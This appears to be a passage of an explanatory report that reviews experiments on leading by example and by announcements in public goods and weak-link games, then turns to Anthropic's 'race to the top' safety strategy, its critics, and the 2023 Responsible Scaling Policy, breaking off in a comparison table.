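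Jack and Recalde tested leaders with real status in 52 communities in rural Bolivia. Each community had an elected, unpaid president who had often not sought the post. Between 9 and 12 residents came to a meeting, where they earned 35 bolivianos for filling in a survey and 10 more for attending, together about a day's farm wage. They could then give money towards environmental books for the local school, at 10 bolivianos a book.

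Each meeting split into two groups, for a total of 104 groups and 580 people. In some groups the president announced a gift first, in others a randomly chosen resident did, and in the rest everyone gave privately. Followers gave once and in private, so nobody could punish or reward them for how much they gave.

| Who gave first | Leader gave | Each follower gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
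| President | 14.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Random resident | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Nobody | – | – | 7.8 |

Jack and Recalde estimate that a president who went first raised a group's total by 9.4 bolivianos, or about 20%, after adjusting for differences between communities and between participants. The margin of error runs from slightly below zero to almost 20 bolivianos. A random resident who went first had no clear effect.

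Nearly all of the increase in the unadjusted averages came from the presidents' own contributions. Presidents who led gave 6.5 bolivianos more than the average person in a group without a leader, while their followers gave the same as people in those groups. The public role seems to have prompted the larger contributions, since presidents who gave privately gave no more than anyone else, though only eight presidents gave privately. Some who led publicly may have been protecting their reputations.

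Followers gave more after a large gift from their leader and less after a small one, which their average gift does not show. When the president gave at least 10 bolivianos, followers were 15 percentage points more likely to give that much than people without a leader. When the president gave less, they were 18 points less likely to give at least 10. When the leader was a random resident, followers were 12 points more likely to give at least 10 after a large gift and 9 points less likely after a small one, though the 9-point drop could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of leader could also easily be due to chance. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people follow a president's example in both directions, but not that they follow it more closely than a random resident's.

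Some of the president's influence came from signalling. Before anyone gave, half of the participants, always including the leader, looked through the books. Followers who had not seen them responded more strongly to the president's gift, as the signalling view predicts. Followers who had seen the books still moved towards the president's example, so status or reciprocity probably mattered too. A central place in a network can't easily explain this, because everyone in the group saw the first gift whoever made it.

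Presidents were also better educated and wealthier than most residents, among other differences. The gap between the leader's gift and the followers' gifts was about as small for random leaders who resembled presidents in these ways as it was for presidents. Jack and Recalde suggest that a president's personal characteristics account for at least some of her influence. But they had only 36 random leaders and had not designed the experiment to answer this question. They also measured influence by the gap between gifts, which can be small even if the leader's gift did not affect the follower's.

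A smaller experiment in Colombia also gives more evidence about how people with status behave than about how others respond to them. Jack and Recalde report that d'Adda (2012) had people in eight villages elect leaders during the experiment. Those leaders were more likely to contribute large amounts and responded less to what others gave.

### Leaders from the same group

Followers may feel they owe more to a leader they see as a member of their own group. They may also expect other followers to cooperate if they all belong to the same group, and Gächter and Renner found that such expectations strongly affect what followers give. Yu and Kocher cite three experiments on group identity. In *Group identity and leading-by-example* (2013), Drouvelis and Nosenzo found that leading by example works better when members share a group identity. Keuschnigg and Schikora (2014) found that it was likely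 to reduce cooperation in religiously mixed groups in India, and Angelova, Güth and Kocher (2019) found the same in groups with both permanent and temporary members.

All three results fit the idea that an example works best among people who see themselves as one group. But they do not replicate one another, because a division between religions may affect people quite differently from a division between permanent and temporary members.

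### Leaders who gain more from the project

Someone who benefits more from a project loses less by contributing to it, which may make her a natural choice to go first, but her followers may also think she should give more than they do. Yu and Kocher tested this with 236 students in 59 groups of four, who each had 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Two members of each group had an MPCR of 0.8 and the other two had 0.4. High-benefit members therefore still lost 0.2 points on each token they contributed, and the others lost 0.6.

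When members get unequal returns, two ideas of fairness conflict: equal contributions and equal earnings. If all four members give 20 tokens, the high-benefit members earn 64 points each and the low-benefit members 32. If the high-benefit members give 20 each, the low-benefit members should give only about 2.2 each for all four to earn the same, 35.6 points. A low-benefit follower who wants equal earnings will add only about a ninth of a token for each token that each high-benefit member gives.

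The table shows roughly how much leaders gave and how followers responded when a leader gave one more token, according to Yu and Kocher's regressions. The last column shows what the leader got back from her three followers, calculated from those responses.

| Leader | Leader gives | Each high-benefit follower adds | Each low-benefit follower adds | Leader gets back, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
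| Appointed, high-benefit | 13.3 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Appointed, low-benefit | 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Volunteer, high-benefit | 14.4 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Volunteer, low-benefit | 14.2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Low-benefit followers contributed little in response to high-benefit leaders, close to the ninth of a token per leader token that equal earnings would require. Under low-benefit leaders, high-benefit followers would have had to contribute far more than the leader to equalize earnings, but they responded about as strongly as low-benefit followers did. Yu and Kocher conclude that followers pick whichever idea of fairness costs them less.

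One more token from an appointed low-benefit leader brought in about 1.3 tokens from her followers, compared with 0.9 for a high-benefit leader, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of the order. Only the high-benefit leader gained from giving the extra token, which cost her 0.2 points and returned 0.74. It cost the low-benefit leader 0.6 points and returned 0.51. Yu and Kocher's earnings data are consistent with this, since high-benefit leaders who gave more earned more, while low-benefit leaders who gave more did not.

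High-benefit members offered to lead 39% of the time and low-benefit members 23%, and the low-benefit members became less willing as the game went on. Groups gave the most, 11.2 tokens per member, when a low-benefit member volunteered. But low-benefit members volunteered more often in the early rounds, when contributions are usually higher. After Yu and Kocher adjusted for the round and for how much members cared about others' earnings, they no longer found clear evidence that groups gave more under low-benefit volunteers than under other leaders.

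With appointed leaders, groups contributed an average of 9.2 tokens per member under high-benefit leaders and 8.2 under low-benefit ones, compared with 7.2 when everyone chose at the same time. There were only 11 or 12 groups of each kind, and none of these differences was statistically significant. According to Yu and Kocher, Ananyev (2019) also found that leaders did not raise cooperation in groups with unequal benefits, even though most members voted for a high-benefit leader.

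Cartwright and Lovett (2013) varied the return on contributions from 0.2 to 0.8 and found no strong evidence that it changed how closely people matched one another's contributions. If it doesn't, a leader may have less trouble with a project that pays everyone little than with one that pays some members much more than others.

Experiments on unequal costs give somewhat better support for letting those who lose least by contributing go first. Yu and Kocher cite two, by Collins (2016) and by Dasgupta and Orman (2013), in which contributions were higher when such people led. This may have a limit, because followers in an experiment by Glöckner and colleagues (2011), which Yu and Kocher also cite, responded more strongly to leaders who lost money by contributing than to leaders who would have profited from it whatever the others did.

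## Leading by words compared with leading by deeds

Leaders who contribute first usually earn less than their followers. They could avoid this if followers responded just as well to an announcement. Economists call an announcement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and does not bind anyone, including the sender.

### Why theory expects cheap talk to fail

If every player in the standard game cares only about money, a follower keeps his tokens whatever he expects the leader to do, so her message makes no difference. A follower who would contribute if the leader did also has reason to doubt her promise, because a selfish leader gains from his contribution and will promise whatever gets him to make it.

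Suppose the leader in the 30-pence game announces that she will contribute, and then both players choose at the same time. The follower dislikes earning either more or less than she does, with α and β both at 0.5. If he is certain that she will contribute, he does too. But if he contributes and she breaks her word, he earns 30 pence and she earns 70, an outcome worth only 10 pence to him. He therefore contributes only if he thinks the chance that she will keep her word is above 75%. If she contributed first instead, he would see her contribution and match it.

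A leader who keeps her word so that followers will believe her next time gains nothing by it if all players are selfish and know that the game will end. *Words versus actions as a means to influence cooperation* (Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues, 2011) shows this by backward induction.

A message may be more useful to conditional cooperators, because their group can settle on everyone giving or on nobody giving. In *Leading by words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2012) argue that one member's message can point the group to the better outcome even if nobody promises anything.

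### Experiments that compared the two

In *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments*, Dannenberg (2015) had some leaders contribute before the rest of their group. Other leaders made a non-binding pledge, and then everyone in the group contributed at the same time. Examples raised contributions significantly, but pledges had only small effects. Pogrebna and colleagues found that announcements did at least as well as examples. In the experiment by Sahin, Eckel and Komai, neither made a significant difference.

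The table shows average contributions as a share of the endowment. Dannenberg's percentages come from Eisenkopf and Kölpin's pooled data.

| Experiment | Players | MPCR | No leader | Example | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dannenberg | 4 | 0.4 | 35% | 52% | Small effect |
| Pogrebna and colleagues | 3 | 0.67 | 33% | 57% | 62% |
| Sahin and colleagues | 6 | 0.83 | 68% | 74% | 74% |

Pogrebna and colleagues recruited 72 participants in Berlin and put them in groups of three that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, each player had €10 and could contribute all of it or nothing. A random draw picked a new leader every round. She either contributed first or announced whether she planned to contribute. After an announcement, all three members chose at the same time. At the end of the round, everyone saw what each member had given.

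| Version | Leader announces | Leader gives | Each follower gives | Leader earns | Each follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | – | €5.13 | €6.00 | €16.33 | €15.45 |
| Announcement | €8.06 | €4.25 | €7.21 | €18.21 | €15.23 |

Leaders announced a contribution in about 129 of 160 rounds and then gave nothing in 62 of those 129, so they broke nearly half of their promises. Followers still gave more than under leaders who had to contribute first, probably because they saw encouraging behaviour more often. Leaders who had to contribute real money did so in only about half of the rounds.

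Announcements also reversed the leader's curse. Leaders earned about €3 more than their followers, because they could ask for cooperation and then keep their own money. Their followers still earned about as much as followers of leaders who contributed first, and more than the €13.33 that the payoff formula gives for members of leaderless groups.

Pogrebna and colleagues' significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat every round as a separate observation, though each version had only eight groups. The small advantage of announcements over examples could easily be due to chance. The advantage of both over having no leader is larger, though it appeared only after the first six rounds, when contributions in the leaderless groups collapsed.

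The return on contributions may help explain why leading by words worked better in Berlin than in Dannenberg's experiment. With Berlin's MPCR of two thirds, a follower who contributes €10 loses €3.33, whatever the leader does. With Dannenberg's MPCR of 0.4, he would lose €6. A follower in the Berlin game therefore needs less trust, or less concern for fairness, to act on a promise. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including group size, so this explanation is untested.

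In an experiment by Sahin and colleagues, the top scorer on a trivia quiz led each group of six for 20 rounds. The leader either contributed first or privately suggested an amount to each member before all six chose. Out of a maximum of 9 units, followers gave an average of 6.35 after an example and 6.59 after a suggestion, compared with 6.14 in groups without a leader. Leaders themselves gave 7.74 when they went first and 6.80 when they made suggestions, so followers gave well below their leader's contribution only when the leader went first.

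People in this experiment already gave so much without a leader that neither kind of leader could raise contributions much. Eisenkopf and Kölpin list its MPCR as 0.2, but Sahin and colleagues themselves give 5/6, at which each unit contributed is worth 5 units to the group. At 5/6, leaders who set an example end up slightly better off than members of leaderless groups, whereas at 0.2 they would have earned less with the same contributions.

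### What a leader can say in her own words

Koukoumelis and colleagues found much larger effects when they let one member write freely. Their groups of four played ten rounds with 25 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. In some groups, a randomly chosen member had up to four minutes to type a message to the other three, who could not reply. This member could write before every round in one version and only before the first round in another.

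Members gave 12.3 tokens on average without messages, 22.2 with a message before every round and 21.8 with a single message at the start. Each version had 18 groups. In both versions with messages, ten groups gave everything they had in each of the first nine rounds, and contributions fell only in the last round.

Güth and colleagues used the same group size, endowment and return. Their groups gave 52% of the endowment under a fixed leader without power and 83% under one who could exclude members, compared with 87% after a single typed message. The comparison slightly favors the message, because Güth's game lasted 16 rounds and its leaderless groups gave less. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that a leader needs power to achieve much.

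Only two of the 36 first messages in the repeated games contained a promise about the writer's own contribution. In 34 messages the writer proposed a specific contribution, which in 29 cases was all 25 tokens. Writers also stressed in 34 messages that everyone had to go along with the proposal, and in 26 they worked out what the members would earn. Koukoumelis and colleagues conclude that groups can cooperate without exchanging promises, although many researchers had thought promises were necessary.

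When the writer could send only one message, groups that did not consistently cooperate fully tended to have received one that lacked a proposal to give everything, a calculation of the payoffs, or both. This does not prove that the omissions made the difference, because the experimenters did not assign the messages, and a writer who works out the payoffs may also be more likely to contribute.

A message also raised contributions when the game lasted only one round, so the prospect of later rounds can't explain the effect. In the one-round version that Koukoumelis and colleagues ran, members gave an average of 6.9 tokens without a message and 14.6 with one. In the first round of the repeated game, the averages were about 14.3 without a message and 22.4 with one. People gave more when they expected to meet again, but a message added about 8 tokens in both cases.

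Free text may therefore raise contributions when numbers alone do not. Pogrebna and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by Bochet, Page and Putterman that supports this. All members of a group could communicate before contributing, and cooperation rose when they talked face to face or typed to each other, but not when they could exchange only numbers. In Pogrebna and colleagues' own experiment, however, announcing €0 or €10 was enough to raise contributions.

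The effect of a suggestion also depends on who makes it. In *Leadership, cheap talk and really cheap talk*, Levy, Padgitt and colleagues (2011) compared suggestions from human leaders with identical suggestions from a computer. Group members responded to the human leaders, whether elected or chosen at random, and ignored the computer. If suggestions worked only by giving the group a common target, the computer's should have worked as well. People may instead read a human leader's suggestion as a hint about what she will give, or feel some obligation to her.

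The human leader's suggestion acted as an upper limit on what members gave. A cautious leader who asks for half of everyone's tokens may get less than half, and people who would have given more may hold back. Most of the writers in Koukoumelis and colleagues' study avoided this problem by asking members to give all their tokens.

### Whether followers can check the leader

A leader who makes an announcement has a stronger reason to keep it if her followers will find out what she gave. The experiments differed in how much followers could learn:

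| Experiment | Message | What members later see of the leader's contribution | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pogrebna and colleagues | €0 or €10 | The amount, under her ID | New draw each round |
| Koukoumelis and colleagues | Free text | One of four unlabelled amounts | Same throughout |
| Sahin and colleagues | A suggested amount for each member | Only the group's average | Same throughout |

All three studies kept the same groups together across rounds, except in Koukoumelis and colleagues' one-round version. But the studies differed in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much checking matters.

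In *Raising the price of talk*, Houser, Levy and colleagues (2014) varied how easily a group could see what its leader did. Leaders' suggestions encouraged cooperation either way. When the leader's action was easy to see, both leaders and other members were more likely to follow the suggestion, and groups cooperated significantly more, earned more and varied less in what they gave. Here a visible deed added to the effect of words, partly by making leaders more likely to do what they had asked of others.

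Eisenkopf and Kölpin cite Eisenkopf's 2020 experiment, *Words and Deeds*, as evidence that a leader's behavioural integrity, the match between what she says and does, fosters cooperation. But they also list it among the studies in which leaders earned less than followers. A leader who matches her words with a contribution may win trust, but the contribution still costs her money.

An announcement that a leader fails to honor can harm later leaders as well as the one who made it. In Berlin, members were less likely to contribute if the previous round's leader had broken her word, even though a random draw had since reassigned the role. Whether that leader had contributed made no clear difference once the regressions controlled for broken announcements, so members seem to have minded the broken promise more than the missing contribution. Followers also contributed more when their leader had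 broken fewer promises in the past, but this may be because less cooperative groups contained more people who broke promises.

The announcements lost some of their effect over time. Followers gave €7.81 on average in rounds 7 to 14 but only €5.42 in the last six rounds, although leaders were still announcing €7.71. By then followers gave no more than they did under leaders who contributed first. In a longer game, announcements might have become less effective than examples, but the experiment ended too early to show whether they would.

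Hiding who gave what does not fully protect a group from a dishonest leader. In an experiment by Koukoumelis and colleagues, one writer gave less in the first round than he had proposed. His group recovered and contributed everything for three rounds, then gave far less after he did this again. The other members could not have known from the amounts that he was responsible, but conditional cooperators may cut back after seeing any low contribution. Sahin and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Wilson and Sell in which cheap talk weakened cooperation overall.

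Some leaders protect their credibility by asking less of their followers. In *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders had private information about the returns on a joint venture and often stood to gain more from investment than their followers did. Leaders sometimes refrained from advising followers to invest, even when the leaders themselves could have profited from giving that advice.

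### Which form leaders choose

Dannenberg also let players decide whether and how to lead. Few chose to contribute first. Most preferred to pledge or not to lead at all, even though examples raised contributions more than pledges did.

The few players who chose to lead by example were particularly cooperative, but having to contribute first also made players give more. Dannenberg could separate these effects because the experiment sometimes overrode the first mover's choice. The players did not know how likely this was, which she acknowledges is a weakness of the design.

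When a leader can choose between contributing first and making a pledge, followers may also doubt her pledge because she chose not to contribute first. This can't fully explain why pledges have a weak effect, though, because their effects were small even when leaders could only make pledges.

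## First movers in weak-link games

A follower in the standard public goods game loses money by matching a generous leader. In a weak-link game, also called the minimum-effort game, everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. A follower therefore earns more by matching a high first move if the others match it too. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, who introduced the game in 1983, imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike on his own land. The whole island floods if the weakest dike breaks, so nobody can neglect his dike and rely on his neighbours'.

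### Why followers gain by matching

Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, used a standard version in which each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 and earns

0.6 + 0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort)

The table shows what a player earns from three of the seven choices.

| Lowest effort among the others | Player chooses 1 | Player chooses 4 | Player chooses 7 |
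|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

In each row, the player earns the most by matching the lowest effort among the others. Choosing less lowers the group's minimum, and choosing more wastes effort. When everyone chooses the same effort level, nobody can gain by being the only one to change, so all seven common levels are equilibria. Everyone would prefer the highest, where each player earns 1.3, compared with 0.7 at the lowest.

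Suppose three members of a group of four have chosen 7 in a weak-link game. The fourth earns 1.3 by also choosing 7 and 0.7 by choosing 1, so a purely selfish person would choose 7. In the standard public goods game, the same person would free-ride, because giving nothing earns more.

### Why groups still sink to low effort

A player who chooses 7 earns only 0.1 if any other member chooses 1. Each extra unit of effort costs him 0.1 and earns him 0.2 if everyone else puts in at least as much, so it raises his expected earnings only if he thinks there is more than a 50% chance that they all will. The larger the group, the more confident he needs to be in each of the others. The table shows how confident he must be, assuming he expects them to choose independently.

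| Players | Sure of each other player, without a leader | Sure of each other follower, after a leader has chosen 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | No other follower |
| 3 | 71% | 50% |
| 4 | 79% | 71% |
| 10 | 93% | 92% |

When a leader chooses high effort, each follower has one fewer person to worry about. In a pair, that leaves the follower with no one else to doubt, but in a group of ten it makes almost no difference unless the leader's choice also makes followers more confident in one another. The leader still has to worry about all the followers.

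Experiments without leaders broadly fit the second column. According to Cartwright and colleagues' review, pairs reach high effort and groups of three do fairly well, but in larger groups effort usually falls quickly to the minimum.

The problem should disappear if players choose one after another and each sees all the earlier choices. The last player gains by matching the lowest effort so far. The player before him can foresee this and does the same, and so on back to the first player, who chooses 7. Backward induction therefore predicts full effort here, although it predicts that nobody gives in the public goods game. Cartwright and colleagues cite two experiments, by Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) and by Li (2007), in which groups of three chose in a fixed order. Average effort ended up about one unit higher than when players chose at the same time, but some groups still failed.

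### Groups with and without a first mover

Cartwright and colleagues tested whether a leader could help a group of four by choosing first, before the other three chose at the same time. They recruited 108 participants at the University of Kent. In some groups a random draw picked the leader, and in others the first person to choose became the leader. Each game lasted ten rounds, and after each round players learned only the lowest effort in the group.

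| Group | Average earnings | Earnings in round 10 | Groups with a minimum of 1 in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, no leader | 0.69 | 0.69 | 10 of 24 |
| Four, appointed leader | 0.74 | 0.83 | 6 of 24 |
| Four, volunteer leader | 0.80 | 0.86 | 4 of 24 |
| Three, no leader | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0 of 12 |

Members of leaderless groups of four earned slightly less than the 0.7 each could have guaranteed by choosing 1. Groups of four with a leader did significantly better, and by the last round they did nearly as well as leaderless groups of three.

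Leaders were most useful after a group had failed. No leaderless group that fell to a minimum of 1 got back to 5 or more. Of the 37 groups with a leader that fell to 1, 12 recovered to that level, in every case because a leader chose 6 or 7. Only three of the 37 reached 7.

Having one fewer person to be unsure about does not fully explain how followers responded. Once the leader has chosen, a follower in a group of four is unsure about two people, the same number as a member of a leaderless group of three. But followers whose leader chose 7 averaged 5.5, compared with 4.2 in the groups of three. Some of this gap could be because leaders choose 7 more often in groups that are already doing well. In the first round, when leaders could not yet know how their group would play, the averages were 5.2 and 4.3, and the difference was still significant.

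### Why leaders often failed

Cartwright and colleagues blame the leaders more than the followers for the disappointing totals. Leaders chose 7 in only about a third of rounds and chose 1 in about a quarter.

The leaders had reason to be cautious, since one who chose 7 needed every follower to choose at least 4 just to earn the 0.7 she could have had for certain. Across both kinds of group, leaders who chose 7 earned 0.73 on average and their followers earned 0.88. This gap resembles the leader's curse in the public goods game, but here a follower who chooses less than the leader usually does so because he doubts the other followers, even though he would earn more if everyone matched her.

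Volunteers did not do significantly better than appointed leaders. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that people who believed leading by example works often waited for someone else to lead. Waiting makes sense because a follower sees the leader's choice before risking anything. A player who plans to choose 1 earns 0.7 whether he leads or follows, so he has no reason to wait. If he does go first, he sets a bad example for the group.

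### Blaming the leader for the size of the group

In a group of ten, even a good leader may fail, and her followers may wrongly conclude that she led badly. In *The Illusion of Leadership*, Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001) had groups of two and ten play the game for two or three rounds. A randomly chosen member then gave a speech urging everyone to make the efficient choice. As expected, group size mattered far more than the speech, and only the small groups succeeded.

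Participants nevertheless credited the leaders of small groups with the success and blamed those of large groups for the failure. A random draw had picked the leaders, so differences in talent can't explain why nearly all the good ones seemed to be in small groups. *The Illusion of Leadership* reports that members of large groups also acted on this misjudgement by voting more often to replace their leaders. To judge a leader fairly, her followers would have to compare their results with those of other groups of the same size.

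Large groups can still coordinate well with a leader. Cartwright and colleagues describe an experiment by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch (2009) with groups of ten, in which the member with the highest test score went first in every round. Groups coordinated well immediately and continued to do so if everyone could see the lowest effort in earlier rounds, but got worse if they could not. Knowing what one member had chosen can hardly explain this, because each follower still had to guess what the other followers would do. The leader's choice probably gave them a common expectation about that.

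### Getting a stuck group to move

Most organizations that want to improve already have a history, and a history of low effort gives members good reason to expect more of it. In an experiment published in 2007, Brandts and Cooper (2005), in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, created such a history on purpose. Groups of four "employees" chose between 0 and 40 hours of effort, in steps of ten, and each earned

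200 − 5 × (own effort) + bonus rate × (lowest effort in the group)

For the first ten rounds, the bonus rate was 6. An employee who raised his effort from 0 to 10 would lose 50 points if anyone else stayed at 0 and gain only 10 if all three of the others also went to 10. He could expect to gain only if he thought each of them was at least 94% likely to do so. By round 10, the minimum effort was 0 in 77 of 86 groups.

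In most groups, a participant then took over as manager. The manager did not work alongside the employees, but could change the bonus rate every round and, in some groups, send messages. The table shows the average minimum effort over the next 20 rounds, by the city where the participants studied.

| City | No messages | Manager writes to employees | Employees can also write to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
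| Cleveland | 5.1 | 15.4 | 28.0 |
| Barcelona | 3.5 | 4.9 | 16.9 |

Average bonus rates were similar in all three versions, so pay can't explain the differences. Brandts and Cooper estimate that asking for more effort raised a manager's profit in that round by about 33%. They also estimate that raising the bonus rate by one point slightly reduced profit, because the extra pay cost more than the extra effort brought in. Managers chose their own messages, so the 33% estimate could partly reflect other things that good managers did. The most effective managers asked for a specific effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it and implied that the pay was good.

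Employees helped mainly by advising the manager. For example, one manager had only been changing the bonus rate, and an employee asked for messages. Effort rose after the manager began sending them.

These managers could not set an example, because they did not choose an effort level themselves. Their success shows that words alone can sometimes shift a weak-link group, whereas leaders' pledges had little effect in Dannenberg's public goods experiment. In a weak-link game, an employee who believes the others will do as the manager asks wants to do it too, even if he cares only about his own pay.

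### Elected leaders

In *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game*, Brandts, Cooper and Weber (2014) made the leader a member of the group. They had 59 groups of five students in Florida play six rounds with the same payoffs, and 55 of the groups ended with a minimum effort of zero. Some groups then got a leader, either drawn at random or elected by members who had seen everyone's past effort and score on a trivia quiz. The leader could write to the others before each round, and then all five chose their effort at the same time. In half of the versions, the bonus rate also rose from 6 to 10.

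The table shows the average minimum effort in the last six of the 12 remaining rounds. The highest possible is 40.

| Leader | Bonus rate stays at 6 | Bonus rate rises to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.2 |
| Random | 19.8 | 30.3 |
| Elected | 25.5 | 38.7 |

A randomly chosen leader with no extra money to offer achieved far more than the higher bonus rate did alone. Every group with an elected leader and the higher rate had a long stretch at full effort.

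Brandts and colleagues found that elected leaders sent more of the messages that work, possibly because they felt more responsible for the result. Followers responded no more strongly to elected leaders than to randomly chosen ones who sent the same kinds of message. Voters tended to choose people who had worked hard and done well in the quiz, but leaders with these traits were no more effective.

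Brandts and colleagues point out that even in weak-link games a leader has some reason to exaggerate. If she intends to work 20 hours whatever happens, she still gains by persuading the others to work 40 hours instead of 0. In the joint-venture experiment by Cooper and colleagues, holding back potentially profitable advice made followers more likely to take the leader's later recommendations.

### Who takes the lead when costs differ

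When group members can see one another's past efforts, any of them can lead without a formal role by raising their own effort and keeping it high until the others catch up. In an earlier experiment, Brandts and Cooper found that groups stuck at low effort usually escape gradually this way, and that several such leaders achieve far more than one.

The members who lose least by trying seem the natural candidates to move first. Brandts, Cooper and Fatas (2006) tested this in *Leadership and Overcoming Coordination Failure with Asymmetric Costs*, using groups of four in Valencia. In one version, an hour of effort cost one member 1 point and the other three 9 points each. After ten rounds, the bonus rate rose from 8 to 14. Choosing 10 hours over 0 then made sense for the low-cost member if they were at least 42% sure that each of the others would also choose 10, while a high-cost member had to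 be 86% sure.

Members with the most common cost in the group, rather than low-cost members, drove the first improvements. Brandts and colleagues suggest that people identify with others in the same position or find them easier to predict. The low-cost member may also have seen little point in moving alone, because his effort gained nothing until all three high-cost members joined him. Cost differences affected how quickly groups improved at first, but these effects faded.

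### Telling the two problems apart

A real group has a coordination problem if each member would gain by doing their part when all the others do theirs. A leader then has to convince each member that the others will act. If a member would not gain even then, the group has a free-riding problem, and the leader has to rely on that member's willingness to reciprocate or on some power over them.

On Hirshleifer's island, a citizen whose neighbours have all built strong dikes gains by strengthening his own, because otherwise his land floods with theirs. The author of the last missing chapter of a joint book gains by finishing it, since the book can't come out without it. But a country does better by not cutting its emissions, even if every other country has cut theirs, when it would bear most of the cost of its cuts and receive only a small share of the benefit. Whether an AI developer is in the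 first kind of situation or the second depends on whether it would gain by skipping a safety measure that all its rivals had taken.

Whether a member gains by working more when everyone else does can differ within a group, and a change in payoffs can reverse it. In Valencia, when the bonus rate was 8, a member with a cost of 9 would have lost 10 points by working 10 hours, even if everyone else had done the same. The group as a whole would have gained 40 points, because the low-cost member would have earned 70 more. Once the rate rose to 14, the high-cost member would have gained 50 points by joining in, and his only remaining reason not to was doubt that the others would do the same.

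## Anthropic's "race to the top": what it did first and what rivals did next

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has bet that rival AI developers will copy the safety measures of a company that keeps up with them commercially. Since 2023 it has been the first to take several such measures. Rivals have often adopted similar measures later, usually in a weaker form, though governments were often asking for the same thing.

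### The strategy

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company worried about AI would build it. It argues that many dangers may appear only in very capable models, and that some safety methods work only on them, so safety researchers need to work on the most capable models of the day. Anthropic admitted that this could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It planned to make public commitments to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organization evaluate its models.

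Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic wants to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed, so that AI companies compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, lists three ways this could work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes rivals to match those practices. And when Anthropic publishes its analyses of risk, the public can oversee the industry better.

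Amodei's main example is hiring. He asks people who accept a job because of some practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few people do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, rivals copy it out of self-interest, to avoid losing staff. But he names neither the practices nor the companies, and he has an obvious interest in believing that the strategy works.

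Rivals can also copy only what they can see. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic may have given up a good deal by holding Claude back, but rivals could hardly see that example at the time.

### The critics' case

A careful company that competes at the frontier also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. If better safety practices cut the chance that each new generation of models causes a disaster from 2% to 1%, but the extra competition produces ten generations in a given period instead of five, the chance of a disaster over that period is about 9.6% either way. If competition speeds up development any more than that, the world would have been safer without the careful company, even though every rival copied its safety practices.

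Critics made this objection as soon as Anthropic published its strategy document. A commenter on the forum version, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, accepted that the company needed money and partners but thought the result looked like "an accelerated race". Matuschak objected in his notes that the document left out the incentives pushing the company to accelerate and did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work.

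Amodei partly concedes this, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He also says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that if Anthropic could set an example from second place, setting an example does not justify racing to be first. Mowshowitz also thinks that even the best current safety practices are far from adequate, so getting everyone to adopt them would do too little good to justify a faster race.

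According to a critique summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. It later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. The critique's complaint is that Anthropic never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

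Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it called for a slowdown in September 2026. A rival might reasonably suspect that a slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead, whatever Amodei's motives.

The disagreement depends largely on how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, which nobody has measured. There is better evidence that Anthropic itself has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

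Anthropic redacted a lot of METR's report. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. His explanation supports one of the critics' assumptions, because it implies that rivals would copy Anthropic's methods for building more powerful models as readily as its safety practices.

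### The safety frameworks of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each higher level required stricter security and stricter limits on release. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities during training, and to pause training if it could not meet the next level's requirements in time. In the announcement, Anthropic said it hoped such policies would create a "race to the top" if other leading companies adopted them.

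Three similar documents appeared within eight months. The table compares how often developers would test models during training and what they would do if their safeguards were not ready. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Document | Date | Test after effective compute grows by | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 4 times | Pause training |
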